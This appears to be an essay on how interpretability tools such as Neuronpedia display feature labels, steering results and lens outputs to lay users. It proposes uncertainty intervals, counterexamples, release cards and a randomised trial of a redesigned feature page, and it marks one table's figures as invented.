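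Another feature on Neuronpedia has two labels written by GPT-4o-mini, one about recipes and ingredients and the other about teaching material on food, gardening and cooking. Without scores, a visitor can't tell which fits better. Lin acknowledged in a June 2025 blog post that automatic labelling often fails, but people looking at a label may never see the post. Neuronpedia's Test and Steer buttons let visitors check a label themselves if they can think of a good test.

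The two scores exist for graphs, and *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes software that fetches them. The page for graphs made with Hanna and colleagues' software has explanations behind its Guide and Info buttons. But Neuronpedia's published file format for uploaded graphs makes the pruning threshold optional, so someone can share a valid graph without recording how much they pruned.

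### Warnings beside the result

The demo of Anthropic's natural language autoencoders sensibly places its warning where people see it as they read the description. It is less clear whether such a warning changes what they conclude. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites evidence that people rely less on wrong answers when an AI expresses doubt, although the effect depends on the wording. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) cites a more encouraging result from *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), in which reminders to verify an AI's answers reduced both over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice).

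TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* describes an experiment with the opposite result. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau asked people to classify images with advice from an AI, and made the advice worse as the experiment went on. Asking people to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to harm it.

A general warning, such as Neuronpedia's line about "unexpected or incorrect explanations", gives people a reason to doubt everything but doesn't help them work out which parts are wrong. A more useful warning would include Lek and colleagues' finding that, for both models on the page, a judge found that the text contradicted or didn't support about 76% of claims. It could then recommend reading for themes.

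The framing of such a number may matter too. In one experiment with medical decisions, emphasising an AI's error rate did more to stop people from following its bad advice than emphasising its accuracy rate.

### Scores with intervals

*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) adds uncertainty intervals to the importance scores from LIME and SHAP, two popular input attribution methods. LIME makes many random changes to one input, records how the model responds, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. With few changes, the scores depend heavily on chance. In an example predicting whether a defendant would be rearrested, 100 changes gave overlapping intervals, so it was unclear which variable mattered most. With 2,000 changes, the intervals narrowed and "Female" was clearly the most important.

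Slack and colleagues tested the 95% intervals by checking how often they contained the score computed from 10,000 changes. The intervals contained it 87.9% to 98.4% of the time, depending on the data and the method, which is fairly close to the target. An interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of changes, so halving the width takes about four times as many changes.

These intervals cover only the uncertainty from random sampling. Even a narrow interval around an importance score doesn't show what would happen if one of a loan applicant's figures went up, which is what many people in Xuan and colleagues' study wanted to know. In Slack and colleagues' study, 31 people with a background in computer science guessed handwritten digits after the researchers had hidden the parts that each method rated most important. Participants made more mistakes when the hidden parts came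 from the new method (30.7% against 25.7%), which suggests that it was better at identifying the important parts. The study didn't test how people read the intervals.

Feature labels could have intervals too. Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* describes a score based on 200 excerpts with some tokens marked. In 100 of them the feature fired on the marked tokens, and in the other 100 the marks are random. A language model reads the label and judges each excerpt. If it is right about a share $p$ of the first group and $q$ of the second, the score is $(p+q)/2$, and its standard error is roughly

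$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{100} + \frac{q(1-q)}{100}}$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.9$, the score is 0.85 with a standard error of 0.025, which gives an interval of about 0.80 to 0.90. A visitor choosing between labels that score 0.85 and 0.82 should therefore treat them as tied.

Some scores should be left off the page. In May 2026, Lin and Chanin tried scoring feature labels with Anthropic's natural language autoencoders. When they converted each label back into an activation and compared it with the feature's direction, the result was almost always very bad. They rated two other methods as only okay and asked readers for tests that are hard to game. Prose descriptions are even harder to score because, as Anthropic points out, nobody can check one directly without knowing what the activation encodes. Putting an interval around the reconstruction score would make it look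 more authoritative without reducing the number of false sentences in the description.

### Counterexamples and trust grades

Top examples show only the passages that activate a feature most strongly. A page could also show a random sample of the passages that activate it, and passages that fit the label but don't activate the feature. EleutherAI's labelling model wrote better labels when given examples of every activation strength, so human readers might benefit too, though nobody appears to have tested this.

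The KnowUrLLM map, a web page titled *When an LLM reads a sentence, what is really in its "brain"?*, teaches visitors to look for counterexamples. It displays 6,000 GPT-2 features from Neuronpedia as dots and walks through four of them. For each one, visitors compare the label with the words that activated the feature, then with the whole sentence. The web address feature is graded "Easy to trust", the Python feature "Useful, but incomplete", and the Star Wars feature "Needs backup". The feature labeled "cats" gets "Do not trust yet" because it fires on the first three letters of "cataracts".

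The example is memorable, and the check requires no mathematics. But one grade has to cover several questions. A "cats" feature that fired on real cats 95% of the time would be good enough for finding text about cats, and a single misfire on a passage about eye surgery can't rule out that level of accuracy. Even a feature that can be trusted to find text may do something unexpected when a user steers it, as the "John" neuron would.

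The page also overinterprets its example. If the label is wrong and the feature responds to the letters c-a-t, there is no reason to think that GPT-2 was representing cats. Yet a cartoon shows a robot thinking of a cat during the operation, and the text says that such gaps can cause hallucination. The page does not test how the feature affects GPT-2's output. The project's write-up notes the danger of generalising from one sample. It reports no test of whether visitors became better at judging labels.

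### Random features and repeated prompts by default

Lin's instructions for steering in a graph tell users to search for a feature, choose a position and set the strength. The software could add a control without asking the user to do anything. It would repeat the run with $k$ other features from the same dictionary, pushed equally hard, and count the number $r$ that changed the answer at least as much. If the chosen feature were no different from the rest, the chance of a result this extreme would be

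$$p = \frac{1 + r}{1 + k}$$

If a user tests 19 random features and none matches the chosen one, $p$ is 5%. This takes 20 runs instead of one. It doesn't protect someone who keeps trying features until one works, because about one in 20 useless features would pass. The page should therefore count the attempts.

Such a control would also show when a push is too strong. If pushing on random features also changes the answer, the push is probably damaging the text. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* reports that smaller models are easy to oversteer when swapping words, and that users have to select fewer layers.

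The software could also run variations of the user's prompt. A user who patches the Eiffel Tower into a sentence about the Colosseum would see the result for that sentence and for nine others with different wording or landmarks. PatchLens already supplies tested prompts in its guided activities, but people who write their own prompts still see one result at a time.

Ten separate grids would be too many, and a single line, "worked on 7 of 10 prompts", would be easier to use. One student in the workshop before PatchLens asked Lincroft and colleagues to separate running the technique from managing its results. The 95% confidence interval for 7 out of 10 is 35% to 93%, so even this result would support only a modest claim.

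### Release cards

Models and tools on Hugging Face usually come with a short description called a card. The card for *Jacobian Lens*, a set of ready-made lenses, lists Anthropic's library, the licence and the Neuronpedia demo, but not which conclusions a lens supports. The card for *jspace-lenses*, a community release, includes the formula and the number of prompts used (1,000), but describes the lenses as a way to read what any layer is "thinking".

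Some projects do better. *The Jacobian lens*, a chapter of an online course, explains which parts of its lens the author fitted and on which 100 prompts. *Jacobian Lens Playground* lets users compare the lens with the plain logit lens, and its instructions explain that 100 prompts are enough for a first attempt while the released lenses use 1,000. These details help someone judge the quality of a lens, but they don't tell a beginner what to make of the word "calculator" at layer 20. A card could do that in a few lines:

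| Method | What a result supports | What would need another test |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples of a feature | It fires strongly on text like this | What it does on other text |
| Steering | This push changes the output | Whether the model normally uses the feature |
| Attribution graph | These links matter in the substitute model | Whether they matter in the real one |
| Jacobian lens | The activation tends to lead to these words | Whether the model used them for this answer |
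| Natural language autoencoder | A theme worth checking | Any specific claim in the description |

A card takes little effort to write, and it gives critics something definite to compare with a later claim. But people who use only the website may never open it, so the last two columns would also need to appear beside the results.

### Teaching people about the limits

Puppart and Aru tested whether a short lesson helps. They randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read a general text about ChatGPT or a longer one that also covered how it works, what it gets wrong and how to use it. The students then solved eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's advice, which was wrong for four of the puzzles.

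| | General text | Longer text |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Rejected right advice | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Average of the two error rates | 37.5% | 42.8% |

Students who read the longer text followed less of the advice, whether it was right or wrong, but only the increase in rejecting right advice was statistically significant. The study was too small to rule out that the lesson reduced over-reliance, since the published figures are compatible with anything from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13. But there is no sign that the lesson made students better at telling right advice from wrong.

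Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, got better results from a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils practised predicting whether a prompt would work, then tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt. Two days later, they used a chatbot to solve six science problems, three of which came with a suggested prompt that left out important information. The 76 pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of these poor prompts, compared with 66.7% among 40 pupils who hadn't attended. When workshop pupils accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other group. Their final scores were also slightly higher (11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3).

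The researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. Trained pupils judged the chatbot's answers more accurately, but the evidence that they were better at telling good prompts from poor ones was inconclusive.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because the Estonian students read for about four minutes, while the French pupils practised and saw the results. Practice with a chatbot also helped in Xuan and colleagues' study. These findings suggest that interpretability tools could replace a page of caveats with a few exercises that have known answers, such as a graph with a missing step or a feature from a random network.

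Asking people if they feel better informed is a poor way to evaluate such lessons. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people who role-played a model's training rated their own AI literacy higher than 133 people in a control group rated theirs. But Clerc and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between pupils' answers to a questionnaire about AI and their scores on the science problems. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which AI-literate people overestimated their performance with ChatGPT more than novices did.

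### One feature page, redesigned

Some displays of internal activations do help lay people. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Multi-Turn Neural Transparency*, tested one in a randomised study with 246 people. The display was a circular chart of a chatbot's activations for several behavioural traits, with a panel tracking how they changed during the conversation. People who saw the activations predicted and judged the chatbot's behaviour better and were less overconfident.

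*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), the researchers' previous study, was less encouraging. People designing their own chatbots misjudged 11 of 15 traits. A similar chart raised their trust but didn't change how they revised their designs. On 15 October 2026, Neuronpedia announced Drift Calibrator, an interface research project with the same laboratory.

The trait chart shows users something they already want to know, which is how the chatbot is behaving. Visitors to a feature page want to know what they can conclude when the feature fires on their text. The redesign below is meant to show them this for a real Neuronpedia feature from layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B. The label is real, but **every figure in the last column is invented**.

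| Part of the page | Now | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "phrases and words indicating warnings or cautions" | The same |
| Do its firings fit the label? | Not shown | 13 of 20 random firings do (41% to 85%) |
| Does it fire on text that fits? | Not shown | On 14 of 20 new warnings (46% to 88%) |
| Examples | Strongest firings | Strongest firings, random firings, and warnings that didn't activate it |
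| Effect of steering | Not shown | More cautious replies on 8 of 10 prompts, against at most 3 of 10 for each of 19 random features |
| What it supports | Not shown | "Often fires on warnings. Does not show that the model considers your prompt dangerous." |

The second and third rows give the label's recall and precision, as EleutherAI uses the terms. A language model could judge the excerpts and write the new warnings, and people could check a sample of its decisions. The top of the page would show the label, the first result and the examples, and readers could open the rest with one click.

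Suppose a visitor pastes in a question about mixing cleaning products, and the feature fires. The current page could easily lead the visitor to conclude that the model has recognised a danger. The redesigned page would show that 7 of the 20 randomly sampled firings had nothing to do with warnings, and would let the visitor read them.

### What the changes would cost

The redesign adds several numbers to a page that many people already find hard to read. PatchLens's pilot users asked for a less crowded grid, and Lin shortened Neuronpedia's labels partly to save space in the graph display. If the new page puts people off, they may get their interpretation from a headline or a screenshot instead.

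Checking Neuronpedia's more than 50 million labels in advance would also require over two billion judgements, at 40 per label. The site could instead run the checks when someone first opens a page and save the results, but that visitor would have to wait.

False reassurance is harder to avoid, because a visitor may take a high score as approval of whatever conclusion they had in mind, even though the test covered only the label. Corrections can also cause new errors. Schuff and colleagues found that adjusting the colours of highlighted words introduced a new distortion. And if the added caveats have the same effect as Puppart and Aru's longer text, people will reject sound conclusions along with unsound ones.

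### A trial of the redesign

A randomised trial could measure both kinds of error. Researchers would prepare 60 feature pages, ten of them from a model with random weights, in both the current and the new design. Each participant would see six pages in one design. Each page would be followed by four conclusions, two that the evidence supports and two that it doesn't, and the participant would decide which were which. The correct answers would have to be the same for both designs, since otherwise participants could score higher with the new design just because it contained more information.

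The main measure would be the average of two error rates: the share of unsupported conclusions a person accepts and the share of supported ones they reject. Someone who accepts everything or rejects everything scores 50%, so being equally suspicious of every conclusion can't improve the score.

The number of people needed in each group is approximately

$$n = 2\,(1.96 + 1.28)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

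where $\delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting and $\sigma$ is how much individuals vary. The constants give a 90% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. If $\delta$ is 8 percentage points and $\sigma$ is 20, each group needs 132 people. Allowing for the exclusion of 15% of participants, the researchers should recruit about 310, roughly five times as many as the 61 in the PatchLens comparison. The value of $\sigma$ is a guess, so a pilot should measure it first.

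Researchers could use the same participants to test whether practice helps. Half of each group would first do ten minutes of exercises with feedback, while the other half spent the time on an unrelated task. The researchers would need no extra participants to measure the average effects of the design and the practice. They would need about four times as many to find out whether practice makes the new design more useful, if that added benefit were as large as the average effects.
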